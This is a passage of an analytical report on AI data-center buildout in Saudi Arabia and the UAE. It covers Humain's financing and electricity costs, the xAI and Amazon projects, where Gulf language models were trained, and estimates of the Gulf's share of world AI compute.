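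It is uncertain whether running models for foreign customers can fill gigawatts of data center capacity. In *The Landlord Question*, a think tank analysis of the Gulf states, Marks argues that Saudi data centers will have to compete for business customers with established sites in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. He considers regional demand reliable but possibly too small for Humain's targets. Chinese developers would be natural customers because they are short of chips, but the American rule of November 2026 requires a license for any Gulf site that rents them a significant amount of computing power.

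Marks also finds that the Gulf has announced far more inference than training. But Humain's sites could still be used for training. AMD advertises its Saudi systems for everything "from model training to inferencing", Nebius could rent its chips to developers who train models, and the American customer hasn't disclosed its plans. The customer's 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems would have roughly a third to almost half of the computing power of the first two Abu Dhabi buildings, enough for a serious training project.

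Few of Humain's statements are easy to verify, because the company is unlisted and doesn't have to publish its sales by customer or country. Amin hopes to list it in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, which would bring audited disclosures. Until then, the strongest evidence comes from its partners. AMD and Al-Moammar are listed companies that can be penalized for misleading investors, so the AMD systems and the 250 MW construction contract are very likely real. Their announcements don't show how many AMD chips are running or how much of the 250 MW is under construction. Satellite images could show the construction progress, but a 1.1 MW cluster is too small to pick out from space.

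### Paying for 3 GW

Amin estimates that a data center costs $11–12 million per megawatt, excluding the chips, which hyperscaler tenants buy themselves. At that rate, 3 GW would cost $33–36 billion. Two other figures support his estimate. Epoch AI's model puts buildings, land and utilities at $12 million per megawatt, and the Al-Saad tender, at about $1 billion for 100 MW, works out to about $10 million per megawatt.

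Humain has to buy the chips for its own cloud. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt. At that price, filling all 3 GW would cost Humain and its tenants another $78 billion.

Much less money than this is in sight:

- **Shareholders:** SR9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in contributions, after Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, acquired 49% of Humain and left the Public Investment Fund with 51%
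- **National Infrastructure Fund:** $667 million, signed in November 2026 under the $1.2 billion framework
- **Blackstone:** $3 billion from the American investment firm, probably the same money as the campus agreement that its data-center company AirTrunk signed in October 2025

These add up to $6.3 billion, enough to build 525 to 570 MW of data centers, not counting the chips. The actual capacity would be lower, because the infrastructure fund's money can also go to GPUs. The $2.5 billion that Humain was seeking from investors in September would pay for about another 220 MW. All of this money together would cover less than half of the 1.9 GW target.

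Humain doesn't need all the money now, and it can borrow more once it has tenants. Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of the financing and outsiders 70%. He told Martin in September that Humain was getting close to this ratio. For 3 GW, the outsiders' share would be $23–25 billion.

Most of the money so far comes directly or indirectly from the Saudi state, which wants to spend less. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal said in an interview with Hancock that the Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely on it less. His firm estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if only about half of the announced capacity gets built. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Winston Ma, an investor and New York University professor, told Bloomberg that the Gulf's giant projects risk becoming high-tech real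 estate without servers unless Western hyperscalers make long-term commitments.

Outside investors may also help Humain get chips. Soliman thinks Humain is bringing them in partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. Aramco's stake doesn't help with that, because the Saudi state controls Aramco too.

### Electricity

The most widely cited figure on power comes from KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research center. In *AI and Energy*, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025) estimate that data centers could use 11.6% of the country's electricity by 2030. This covers all Saudi data centers, including those for ordinary servers, although Marks and others describe it as the share for AI data centers. The figure is also the highest of three scenarios, which the researchers call "what-if" analyses, not predictions.

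| KAPSARC scenario for 2030 | Capacity (MW) | Electricity (TWh a year) | Share of national demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low growth, without AI expansion | 1,050 | 10.2 | 2.8% |
| Moderate AI growth | 2,000 | 20.2 | 5.5% |
| High AI growth | 4,100 | 42.2 | 11.6% |

Saudi data centers used 2.8 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 0.85% of national consumption. On the high scenario's assumptions, 1.9 GW of Humain data centers would use about 20 TWh a year, or 5.4% of national demand in 2030, and 3 GW would use 8.5%. The 84 MW Nvidia order would use about 0.25%. Grid capacity probably won't limit Humain in the next two years, and Amin says he isn't worried about it.

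If data centers draw several gigawatts, subsidizing their electricity becomes expensive for the government. Marks points out that the state can easily cover the gap between its low tariffs and the cost of generation when data centers use 1% of the country's power. At 11%, it would have to spend heavily or pass the cost on to households, factories or the data centers. Charging the data centers more would weaken Humain's main selling point.

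Cheap electricity is only a small advantage for AI data centers, because chips cost so much more than power. The Saudi electricity tariff for cloud computing is about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, against roughly 9 cents for American industry. With KAPSARC's typical values for cooling and use, a data center with 100 MW of computing equipment needs about 1.05 TWh a year, so the lower tariff saves around $44 million annually. Building and equipping the same site costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's rate, and five years of cheaper power would save a customer about 6% of that. Leaving halls empty for a few months could cost Humain more than its cheap electricity saves in a year. KAPSARC's own cost analysis similarly finds that how fully a data center is used, and how efficient its chips are, matter more than the tariff.

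## The Saudi projects for xAI and Amazon

A large foreign tenant could keep Humain's data halls full for years. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Humain announced agreements with two American companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would get a data center of at least 500 MW, and Amazon would run up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. These projects are the most likely way for frontier training to reach Saudi Arabia. xAI trains frontier models, Amazon supplies chips to Anthropic, which also trains them, and the partners said both sites would be for training as well as inference. A year after the announcement, neither project is known to have any chips running.

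### What xAI and Humain agreed

xAI and Humain signed a "framework agreement", according to HUMAIN (2025). Such agreements usually record what the parties intend to do and leave the price, site and schedule to later contracts. The two companies would develop a network of Saudi data centers, beginning with the 500 MW flagship, for "training, deploying, and scaling frontier AI models". It would be xAI's first large deployment outside the United States. They would also offer Grok, xAI's family of models, to government bodies and companies throughout the kingdom, which is inference and could start from data centers elsewhere.

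xAI would probably be a tenant. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would supply the chips, told investors that Humain would be "hosting" xAI, according to Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*.

A 500 MW site filled with GB300s would provide roughly 400,000 to 640,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was using a total of 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Saudi site would have increased xAI's computing capacity by at least half, and might have doubled it.

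xAI and Humain may have planned to start much smaller. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports a first cluster of about 18,000 GB300s for training future Grok models, which would be equivalent to 45,000 H100s and draw about 35 MW. Neither company mentioned the 18,000 chips in its announcement. Nvidia had announced a supercomputer with the same number of chips for Humain six months earlier, so Middle East AI News may have confused the two projects, or Humain may have decided to give that machine to xAI.

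Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early February 2026, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares, according to HUMAIN (2026). xAI is now a division of SpaceX, which went public on June 12, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

Humain's investment went to xAI, so it doesn't pay for the Saudi data center. At Humain's estimate of $11–12 million per megawatt, the $3 billion would have paid for 250 to 270 MW of data center capacity, excluding chips, or about half of the flagship. The stake gives Humain an interest in SpaceX's success and perhaps easier access to Musk, but a minority shareholder can't make SpaceX build in Saudi Arabia. Humain might eventually sell the shares to pay for construction.

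### What exists a year later

Neither Humain nor SpaceX appears to have announced a site, a binding contract, financing, a chip order or any construction for the 500 MW project. *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that the companies had not revealed a location in November 2025. Humain's February 2026 statement, apparently the most recent on the project, says the two companies have "committed" to more than 500 MW. That is a stronger word than "framework", but the statement adds no location, price or date.

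Humain's other activity since then doesn't fill the gap. It received its first Nvidia shipment in late December 2025, months before the UAE's first delivery became public. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reports that Amin wanted the chips running within days, before the new year, so the shipment must have been small and meant for an existing building. That fits the 1.1 MW cloud Humain was running in September 2026.

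Nebius is the first customer at Humain's Oxagon campus. An American company that no source identifies is due to get 50 MW of Nvidia chips by June 2027. The company could be SpaceX, but 50 MW would be a tenth of the flagship's capacity.

The loans Humain signed in November 2026 are slightly more promising. One pays for chips for about 25 MW, and the other, worth up to $373 million, pays for substations and grid connections for up to 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Grid connections of that size could supply xAI's data center, but also any other tenant's.

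Khazna's first Abu Dhabi buildings took 18 months to build. At that pace, xAI's first Saudi halls would open in mid-2028 if construction started in January 2027. The full 500 MW would probably take longer.

### Whether xAI still needs the site

In May 2026 xAI began renting its chips to a competitor, Anthropic, which took all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 alone was nearly half the computing capacity xAI had been using at the end of 2025.

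The simplest explanation is that xAI had more chips than it needed. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the rental as "monetizing dormant capacity". xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and could apparently spare the older site. It has little reason to build a training site abroad if it can rent out half its chips.

Morningstar also sees the rental as proof that SpaceX's data centers are a business of their own, and SpaceX's later results support this view. In the second quarter of 2026, cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the AI division's $2.56 billion in revenue, and the contracts signed that quarter were worth $14.1 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). ICT Business reports that Google and the startup Reflection AI are also customers, and that SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the same quarter. A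 company that only wanted to rent out idle chips would have cut its spending. xAI may have started renting out chips because it had some to spare, and then found that it paid well.

A company that sells compute could still use a Saudi site to add to the capacity it sells. Its customers would then decide whether to use the chips for training or inference, and the original idea of training Grok in Saudi Arabia would matter less.

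The site has also become small by SpaceX's standards. The company aims for up to 20 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2027 and considers 15 GW more realistic, according to S&P Global (2026). The Saudi site's 500 MW would be about 3% of 15 GW, though even 15 GW looks very optimistic for a company that had 1.4 GW in mid-2026. Colossus 2 alone grew by roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents between the end of 2025 and November 2026, two to three times what the Saudi site would hold if it were full of GB300s.

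Export rules are probably a bigger obstacle than money, because SpaceX would need licenses for Saudi Arabia that it doesn't need for the UAE. By Epoch AI's figure for typical costs, 500 MW would cost $19 billion including chips, not much more than SpaceX's AI spending in a single quarter.

Lower costs are the best argument for going ahead with the project. Kahn reports that Saudi Arabia expects to run AI software for 30% less than it would cost in the United States. Cheap electricity would account for only a small part of that saving, so most of it would have to come from cheaper construction, faster permits or subsidies. If Humain can deliver the saving, SpaceX might return when it runs short of sites in the United States. On present evidence, the full 500 MW is unlikely to be running before 2029, and xAI may never build it.

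### Amazon's AI Zone in Riyadh

Amazon's project is smaller than xAI's and has a target date. In May 2025, Amazon and Humain announced "plans to invest $5 billion-plus" in an "AI Zone", a sum that also covers cloud services and workforce training. Amazon is separately spending $5.3 billion on a Saudi cloud region, a group of data centers for general computing. *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (Rijo, 2026) combines the two projects in its headline but separates them in the article.

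Amazon announced in August 2026 that the cloud region was on track to open that December. Its opening won't mean that the AI Zone is working. Amazon and Humain plan to make up to 50 MW available in the Zone by 2028, but neither appears to have reported finished buildings or installed chips there.

Humain is to provide the building, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, will install and manage the chips, according to Gulf Construction's *AWS, HUMAIN to set up unique Saudi AI zone*. The companies haven't disclosed who will own the chips, and Amin has mentioned a "groundbreaking commercial model" without explaining it. If Humain buys them, 150,000 GB300s would cost it about $7.5 billion, more than it has raised from all its known sources.

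The 150,000 figure comes from Amazon's announcement of November 2025, which covers both Nvidia's GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips. Kahn and Saudi Gazette both describe all 150,000 as Nvidia chips, which would make the project look larger than it may be. Amazon hasn't published the mix, so the table below gives three possibilities. It assumes that:

- a GB300 draws 1.94 kW in its rack and equals 2.5 H100s
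- a Trainium chip has two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, about right for the Trainium2 generation
- Trainium chips provide 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, as at Amazon's New Carlisle site

| Chip mix | Power for 150,000 chips (MW) | H100-equivalents in 150,000 chips | Chips that fit in 50 MW | H100-equivalents in 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GB300 | 290 | 375,000 | 26,000 | 64,000 |
| Half of each | 210 | 240,000 | 36,000 | 57,000 |
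| All Trainium2 | 130 | 100,000 | 59,000 | 40,000 |

If the 50 MW includes cooling and electrical losses, the figures in the last two columns fall by up to 30%. Newer chips would raise the computing capacity. Epoch AI projects 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt for later buildings in Abu Dhabi, and at that rate 50 MW would provide 110,000 H100-equivalents.

Rijo treats the 50 MW as the power supply for all 150,000 chips, but that would leave each chip only a third of a kilowatt. On the assumptions used here, a Trainium2 needs more than twice that, and a GB300 about six times. So either the 50 MW is a first phase or the companies have shrunk the project. Amin had called the AI Zone the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey", but Amazon's August announcement mentions neither the 150,000 chips nor any capacity beyond the 50 MW.

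With 150,000 GB300s, the AI Zone would have had more than twice the power of the largest training run in Epoch AI's database, but at 50 MW it has about half that run's power. That is still enough to fine-tune models, train smaller ones or generate attempts for another site's reinforcement learning. Amazon and Humain plan to develop Arabic models together, including Humain's ALLaM, and the Zone would be a natural place to train them.

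Amazon's customers will probably use much of the capacity for inference. The AI Zone will offer Amazon's Bedrock, which gives companies access to models from many developers, and SageMaker, which provides tools for training. A Saudi bank, for example, could use both, but it would probably run models every day and fine-tune them only occasionally.

### How firm the agreements are

Anthropic's rental of the Colossus sites shows what a firmer agreement contains. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from the prospectus SpaceX published before listing its shares.

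| Term | Anthropic and SpaceX | xAI and Humain | Amazon and Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Customer "has agreed to pay" | "Framework agreement" | "Plans to provide, deploy and manage" |
| Capacity | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | 500 MW or more | "Up to" 150,000 chips, later "up to" 50 MW |
| Site | Memphis, already running | None announced | Riyadh |
| Price | $1.25 billion a month | None announced | None announced |
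| Dates | May 2026 to May 2029 | None announced | By 2028 |
| Ending it early | 90 days' notice from either side | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Amazon's *Latest news about AWS* calls the Riyadh plan "a commitment to deliver up to 50MW", which Amazon could technically meet by delivering 1MW. A binding commitment would include a minimum capacity, a delivery date and a penalty for missing either.

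xAI's public promises are even looser than Humain's. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) doesn't give any capacity for the Saudi data centers. Musk did give the 500 MW figure at the forum, where he said that xAI "plans to develop" the site, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

Even a binding contract may guarantee less than its headline value. Anthropic's payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX can count on only 90 days of payments, or about $3.75 billion at the full rate. The Colossus deal is still much firmer than the Saudi ones because the chips were already installed when Anthropic signed.

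Humain may have stricter private contracts with either company. If SpaceX has promised to spend billions of dollars in Saudi Arabia, that commitment should eventually appear in its filings, since it now has to report to public shareholders. A new US export license would be another early sign, because the xAI data center would need several times as many chips as Humain's approval covers.

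## Where Gulf developers have trained their own models

Abu Dhabi and Saudi developers have trained their own language models since about 2022, mostly abroad or at sites they haven't disclosed. The only runs known to have taken place in the Gulf are three small ones in the UAE. The largest took about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train the Gulf's biggest model.

A Gulf institution can own a model that it trained on chips rented in another country, or pay for chips that stay abroad, as G42 did in California. Neither arrangement involves a Gulf data center, so where the machines are matters more here than who owns the model.

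When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, outsiders can estimate it with a standard formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to change the weights.

### Noor and Falcon

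The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center in Abu Dhabi, carried out the three UAE runs. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of four Arabic models that TII built with the French company LightOn. The paper appeared in October 2026, but its references suggest the work dates from about 2022.

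TII trained the three larger Noor models on its own A100s in the UAE. The biggest has 13 billion parameters and took 33,000 chip-hours to train, or 1.2 × 10²² operations. The three runs together used 39.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, which the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus could use in 12 minutes. TII ran the early experiments and trained the smallest model abroad, on a supercomputer in Luxembourg.

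TII trained its next family of models, Falcon, on chips rented from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. It used up to 384 A100s for the 40-billion-parameter version, according to AWS, and up to 4,096 for the 180-billion-parameter version, Falcon-180B, which it finished in the first half of 2023. Training Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 300 times as many as the largest Noor model.

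TII rented cloud computing to save money. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) contrasts the cloud with "expensive dedicated HPC resources", meaning supercomputers reserved for one user. Export controls don't explain the choice, because the US extended its AI-chip controls to the UAE only in the second half of 2023, after TII had finished the training run.

TII almost certainly trained Falcon-180B outside the Gulf, though its description of the hardware doesn't include a location. All the chips had to share one "spine", the top layer of a data center's network, so the run took place at a single site. Northflank's *Deploy onto p4d.24xlarge nodes on Amazon Web Services* lists 13 regions where Amazon offers the type of server TII used, and none is in the Middle East. The list is probably more recent than the run, but Amazon is unlikely to have had thousands of these chips in the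 UAE and then removed them all.

Amazon's UAE region has since gained other AI chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6e instances now available in the UAE region* (2026) advertises servers with up to eight Nvidia L40S chips, mainly for running models and for 3D graphics. These servers would be a poor choice for pre-training a large model.

TII trained later Falcon models on newer chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 1,024 H100s for Falcon 3 and 4,096 for Falcon-H1. The largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same as for Falcon-180B two years earlier. In May 2025 Amazon said the Falcon models were "trained on AWS infrastructure" but did not specify versions or regions.

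### Jais and G42's machines in California

Jais is a family of Arabic and English models developed by Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, the G42 company Inception, and Cerebras, an American company that makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer. According to *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the partners trained the first version on 16 Cerebras systems in Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer "built in partnership with G42".

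Jais 2 is much larger. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, which took about 9 × 10²³ operations. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that the final runs used up to 64 systems in the supercomputers Condor Galaxy 1 and Condor Galaxy 2. G42 financed both machines, which are in California. Because the chips never left the United States, G42 could use them without a license to export them to Abu Dhabi.

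The last stage of Jais 2's training, a round of reinforcement learning, ran on A100s and H100s instead. Its location is unknown, so some of it may have run in the UAE, though this stage was probably small.

The partners also use Cerebras hardware to run the Jais 2 chat app. *K2-Think* (2025) reports that MBZUAI runs a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on Cerebras hardware too. Even inference for a Gulf-owned model therefore may not happen in the Gulf.

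### K2, the largest Gulf model

MBZUAI also makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an early version with 65 billion parameters, which took about 100 days to train on 480 A100s. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, which is typical, the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations. The paper's carbon figures match the average for the American power grid, which suggests but doesn't prove that the model was trained in the United States.

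K2-V2, from December 2025, took more compute than any other Gulf model with published figures. It has 70 billion parameters, and MBZUAI trained it in two main stages:

- pre-training on 12.25 trillion tokens: 5.15 × 10²⁴ operations
- further training on 2.7 trillion tokens, mainly for reasoning and long documents: 1.14 × 10²⁴ operations
- total: 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The settings in *K2-V2* (2025) also reveal the size of the cluster. Each training step used 1,200 pieces of text, and each group of eight chips handled three of them:

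1,200 ÷ 3 × 8 = 3,200 Nvidia H200s

At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 2.2 MW, or perhaps 4 MW with the rest of the servers. A single hall in Khazna's 20-hall Ajman data center would have enough power for that.

The K2-V2 paper's hardware section describes the servers and their network but not their location. It is possible but unlikely that they were in the UAE. In the month MBZUAI published K2-V2, Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala said the country had a "couple of thousand" chips, presumably not counting Microsoft's. That is fewer than the 3,200 that K2-V2 needed or the 4,096 that TII used for Falcon-H1. Microsoft had some H200s in the UAE, but it said it was using its first batch of chips there to serve customers, and K2-V2's cluster would have taken up almost half of that batch's computing capacity.

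### ALLaM and Humain's partners

ALLaM is a Saudi family of Arabic and English models that Humain now develops. According to *ALLaM* (2024), its developers had between 128 and 1,024 A100s at different times and used about 5 million chip-hours in all. The chips averaged roughly 150 trillion operations a second:

5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 150 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This total covers several models, so no single ALLaM model took that much. The description of the cluster doesn't include its location.

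Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, gave Martin a higher figure for ALLaM, about 4,000 GPUs, and said that OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. He may have meant a later version of ALLaM. He was also comparing one project with a whole company, though if anything he understated OpenAI's lead, since OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

Amin named shortages of compute and skilled researchers as obstacles to building a frontier model, and he didn't think anyone in the Middle East could yet claim to have built one. For now, Humain is relying on open-weight models, which it can keep running even if a foreign government or company cuts off access to other models. The United States had already temporarily restricted access to some models before the interview.

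Humain has two main partners for this strategy. Reflection AI, an American startup, is helping to improve ALLaM and teaching Humain's staff to do the same work. Amin also mentioned an agreement with the French developer Mistral, in connection with his plan for a marketplace of open models. The marketplace would need chips for inference but would not require any pre-training in the kingdom.

Amin wants ALLaM to become a frontier model eventually. That would take far more compute than Humain's 1.1 MW Nvidia cloud can provide, but the training wouldn't have to happen in Saudi Arabia. Reflection AI already rents chips from SpaceX, so it could do its share of the work in the United States.

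Qatar has also chosen to adapt foreign models. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) estimates that training a competitive model with 27 billion parameters from scratch would take 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, "far exceeding our available compute budget". Fanar's developers therefore continued training Google's open-weight Gemma on Arabic data. Even the top of that range is about a sixth of the operations used to train K2-V2.

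### The models of 2026

No Gulf model from 2026 is known to have been trained at a Gulf site. Jais 2, the best-documented model, was trained mainly in California.

In January TII released three Falcon-H1-Arabic models, described in Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*. The largest received about 317 billion tokens of additional training, which would take 6.5 × 10²² operations, or less than 2% of the compute used to train the original Falcon-H1. TII could have done this in about two weeks with 500 A100s at the speed it reported for Noor. The same month it published *Falcon-H1R* (2026), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both projects are small enough for TII to have done the training in the UAE, but there is no evidence that it did.

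### How far the Gulf runs are from the frontier

The table compares the main runs. For ALLaM, the figures cover the whole project.

| Model | Chips | Operations | Source of the chips | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor 13B, about 2022 | A100s, number unknown | 1.2 × 10²² | TII's own | UAE |
| Falcon-180B, 2023 | Up to 4,096 A100s | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Rented from Amazon | Almost certainly outside the Gulf |
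| ALLaM, 2024 | 128–1,024 A100s | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | Unknown |
| Falcon-H1 34B, 2025 | 4,096 H100s | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Probably rented from Amazon | Unknown |
| K2-V2, 2025 | 3,200 H200s | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | Unknown, probably outside the Gulf |
| Jais 2 70B, 2026 | Up to 64 Cerebras systems | 9 × 10²³ | Financed by G42 | California |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly took 1.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train, four to five times as many as Falcon-180B. This estimate relies on leaks. If it is right, MBZUAI's largest run used between a third and two-fifths as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years earlier.

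The gap with recent frontier models is much wider. The 100 MW or so that the largest run in Epoch AI's database drew is enough for about 90,000 H100-equivalents, at the average efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, half its 8-bit speed. If the chips averaged 40% of that for 90 days, the run took:

90,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations

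That is about 45 times as much as K2-V2. The true ratio could easily be half or double that, since the run length and chip efficiency are assumptions. It could be higher still for the newest models.

According to a chart in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The chart assigns each model to its developer's country, not the country where the chips are, so if OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, that compute would count as American.

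### What the record says about a 1 GW site

The Gulf has done little training, mostly because it had few chips. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings would change that if filled with GB300s. At 40% of peak speed, they could do about 10²⁰ operations a second. In principle, they could repeat all of K2-V2's training in about 17 hours and complete the frontier-sized run estimated above in about a month.

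The shortage of researchers is harder to fix, but it limits Gulf developers much more than foreign ones. Engineers at an American company can run a training job in Abu Dhabi from California, just as Abu Dhabi's developers trained their models on machines in California. TII and MBZUAI also have more experience than the size of their models suggests. TII wrote its own software for splitting a model across thousands of chips, and MBZUAI built a system that detects a failing training run and restarts it from the last good copy of the model.

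Gulf developers may not train their models at home even when they can. TII trained Falcon-180B on computing capacity rented from Amazon because that was cheaper, although it already had a cluster in the UAE and faced no American chip controls there. To get Abu Dhabi's developers to train locally, G42 may have to offer competitive prices, or the government may have to direct them to use local chips.

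Even if they all moved their training home, they would need little of the campus's capacity. A run the size of K2-V2 on the same chips would use about 4 MW, or 2% of the capacity of the first two buildings. A run ten times as large would use 20% of those buildings' capacity, or 4% of the full gigawatt.

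## Estimates of the Gulf's share of world AI compute

The AI chips known to be running in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in December 2026 amount to roughly 0.1% of the world's AI compute. Even this estimate assumes that Microsoft has installed every chip it had licenses for in 2025, and that Humain's AMD and Groq clusters, whose sizes aren't public, are each about ten times as large as its Nvidia cloud.

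Published figures are much higher. Humain wants to handle 7% of the world's AI training and inference by 2030. A ranking from August 2025 put the UAE second in the world, with almost 60 times as much AI compute as China. Expected growth explains some of the difference, but most of it arises because the figures measure different things.

### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million of those were running, assuming three months between sale and use.

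Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on financial reports, analysts and the press, because most chip designers don't publish exact sales. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of AI computing capacity. It leaves out smaller designers such as Groq, so the true total is probably a little higher. The estimates for most individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

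The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Growth has since slowed slightly, to 2.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in new sales at 2.5 times a year. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so for 2027 a figure near 2.5 is more likely than 3. The table applies both rates and assumes that Stargate UAE keeps to Epoch AI's schedule.

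| Date | World, chips sold (million H100-equivalents) | World, chips running (million) | Stargate UAE (million) | Share of chips sold | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2026 | 50–60 | 40–48 | 0.25 | 0.4–0.5% | 0.5–0.6% |
| January 2028 | 125–180 | 100–144 | 2.0 | 1.1–1.6% | 1.4–2.0% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because the Stargate UAE figures are for working chips. But both Stargate UAE rows are optimistic, because the first 200 MW is still being commissioned and the full gigawatt will probably open late.

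Once complete, Stargate UAE would be among the largest AI sites in the world today, but it is small compared with the industry's current output. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, which is as much computing power as Stargate UAE will have at 1 GW.

### The ranking that put the UAE second

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, published in August 2025 by the Texas data-center company TRG Datacenters, credited the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the UAE with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. China came seventh with 400,000. *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025) presented the ranking as a sign that the Gulf's AI ambitions were starting to succeed.

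The UAE figure can't describe chips that existed. It is larger than Epoch AI's estimate for every AI chip sold in the world by the end of 2025, four months after the ranking came out. TRG also gave the UAE only 188,000 chips:

23,100,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 188,000 chips ≈ 123 H100s per chip

A GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s. The same division gives 133 for Saudi Arabia, but a perfectly ordinary 2.4 for France and India.

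TRG took its data from an Epoch AI list of large groups of AI chips, or clusters. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the list includes planned clusters, labeled "Planned" so that users can filter them out. TRG evidently left them in. The clearest evidence is the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), which uses the same data but separates existing clusters from planned ones. Its figures are in 16-bit operations per second, and dividing them by 10¹⁵, roughly what one H100 performs, converts them to H100 equivalents.

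| Region | Existing, July 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Existing plus planned to 2030 (million) | TRG Datacenters' figure (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 | 41 | 39.7 |
| European Union | 0.08 | 2.6 | 2.5 (France, Finland and Germany) |
| China | 0.36 | Not given | 0.4 |
| Rest of the world | 0.2 | 32 | 36.7 (UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, India and the UK) |

TRG's numbers are close to the totals that include planned clusters, except for China, where they match existing clusters alone because little information is available about Chinese plans. TRG therefore compared what the UAE hoped to have around 2030 with what China already had in 2025. The chip counts probably went wrong because a cluster planned for 2030 often has an announced power capacity but no announced number of chips, so it would add to the UAE's computing power without adding to its chip count.

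TRG may also have counted some of the UAE's plans twice. Its figure of 6.4 GW for the country is roughly the sum of the 5 GW campus, the 1 GW Stargate UAE inside it and a few smaller sites. Epoch AI recommends a version of its data that removes possible duplicates. TRG may have used the unfiltered version, since it analyzed 746 clusters, while Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* describes a database of "over 500".

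Even without planned sites, the list would be a poor basis for a ranking. It covered only 10–20% of the world's existing capacity, with especially large gaps for China, and Epoch AI has since stopped maintaining it. Announced megaprojects are also much easier to find than working server halls, so a country with big plans and few chips ranks too high. Still, the list was good enough to show that the UAE wasn't second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch AI's analysis of the list, gives the United States about 75% of the listed computing power and China 15%.

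A realistic estimate of the UAE's AI compute at the end of 2025 is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This combines Microsoft's first batch of chips with the "couple of thousand" that Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala mentioned that December. That is less than 0.1% of the world total. TRG's figure for the UAE is more than 2,000 times as high.

### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

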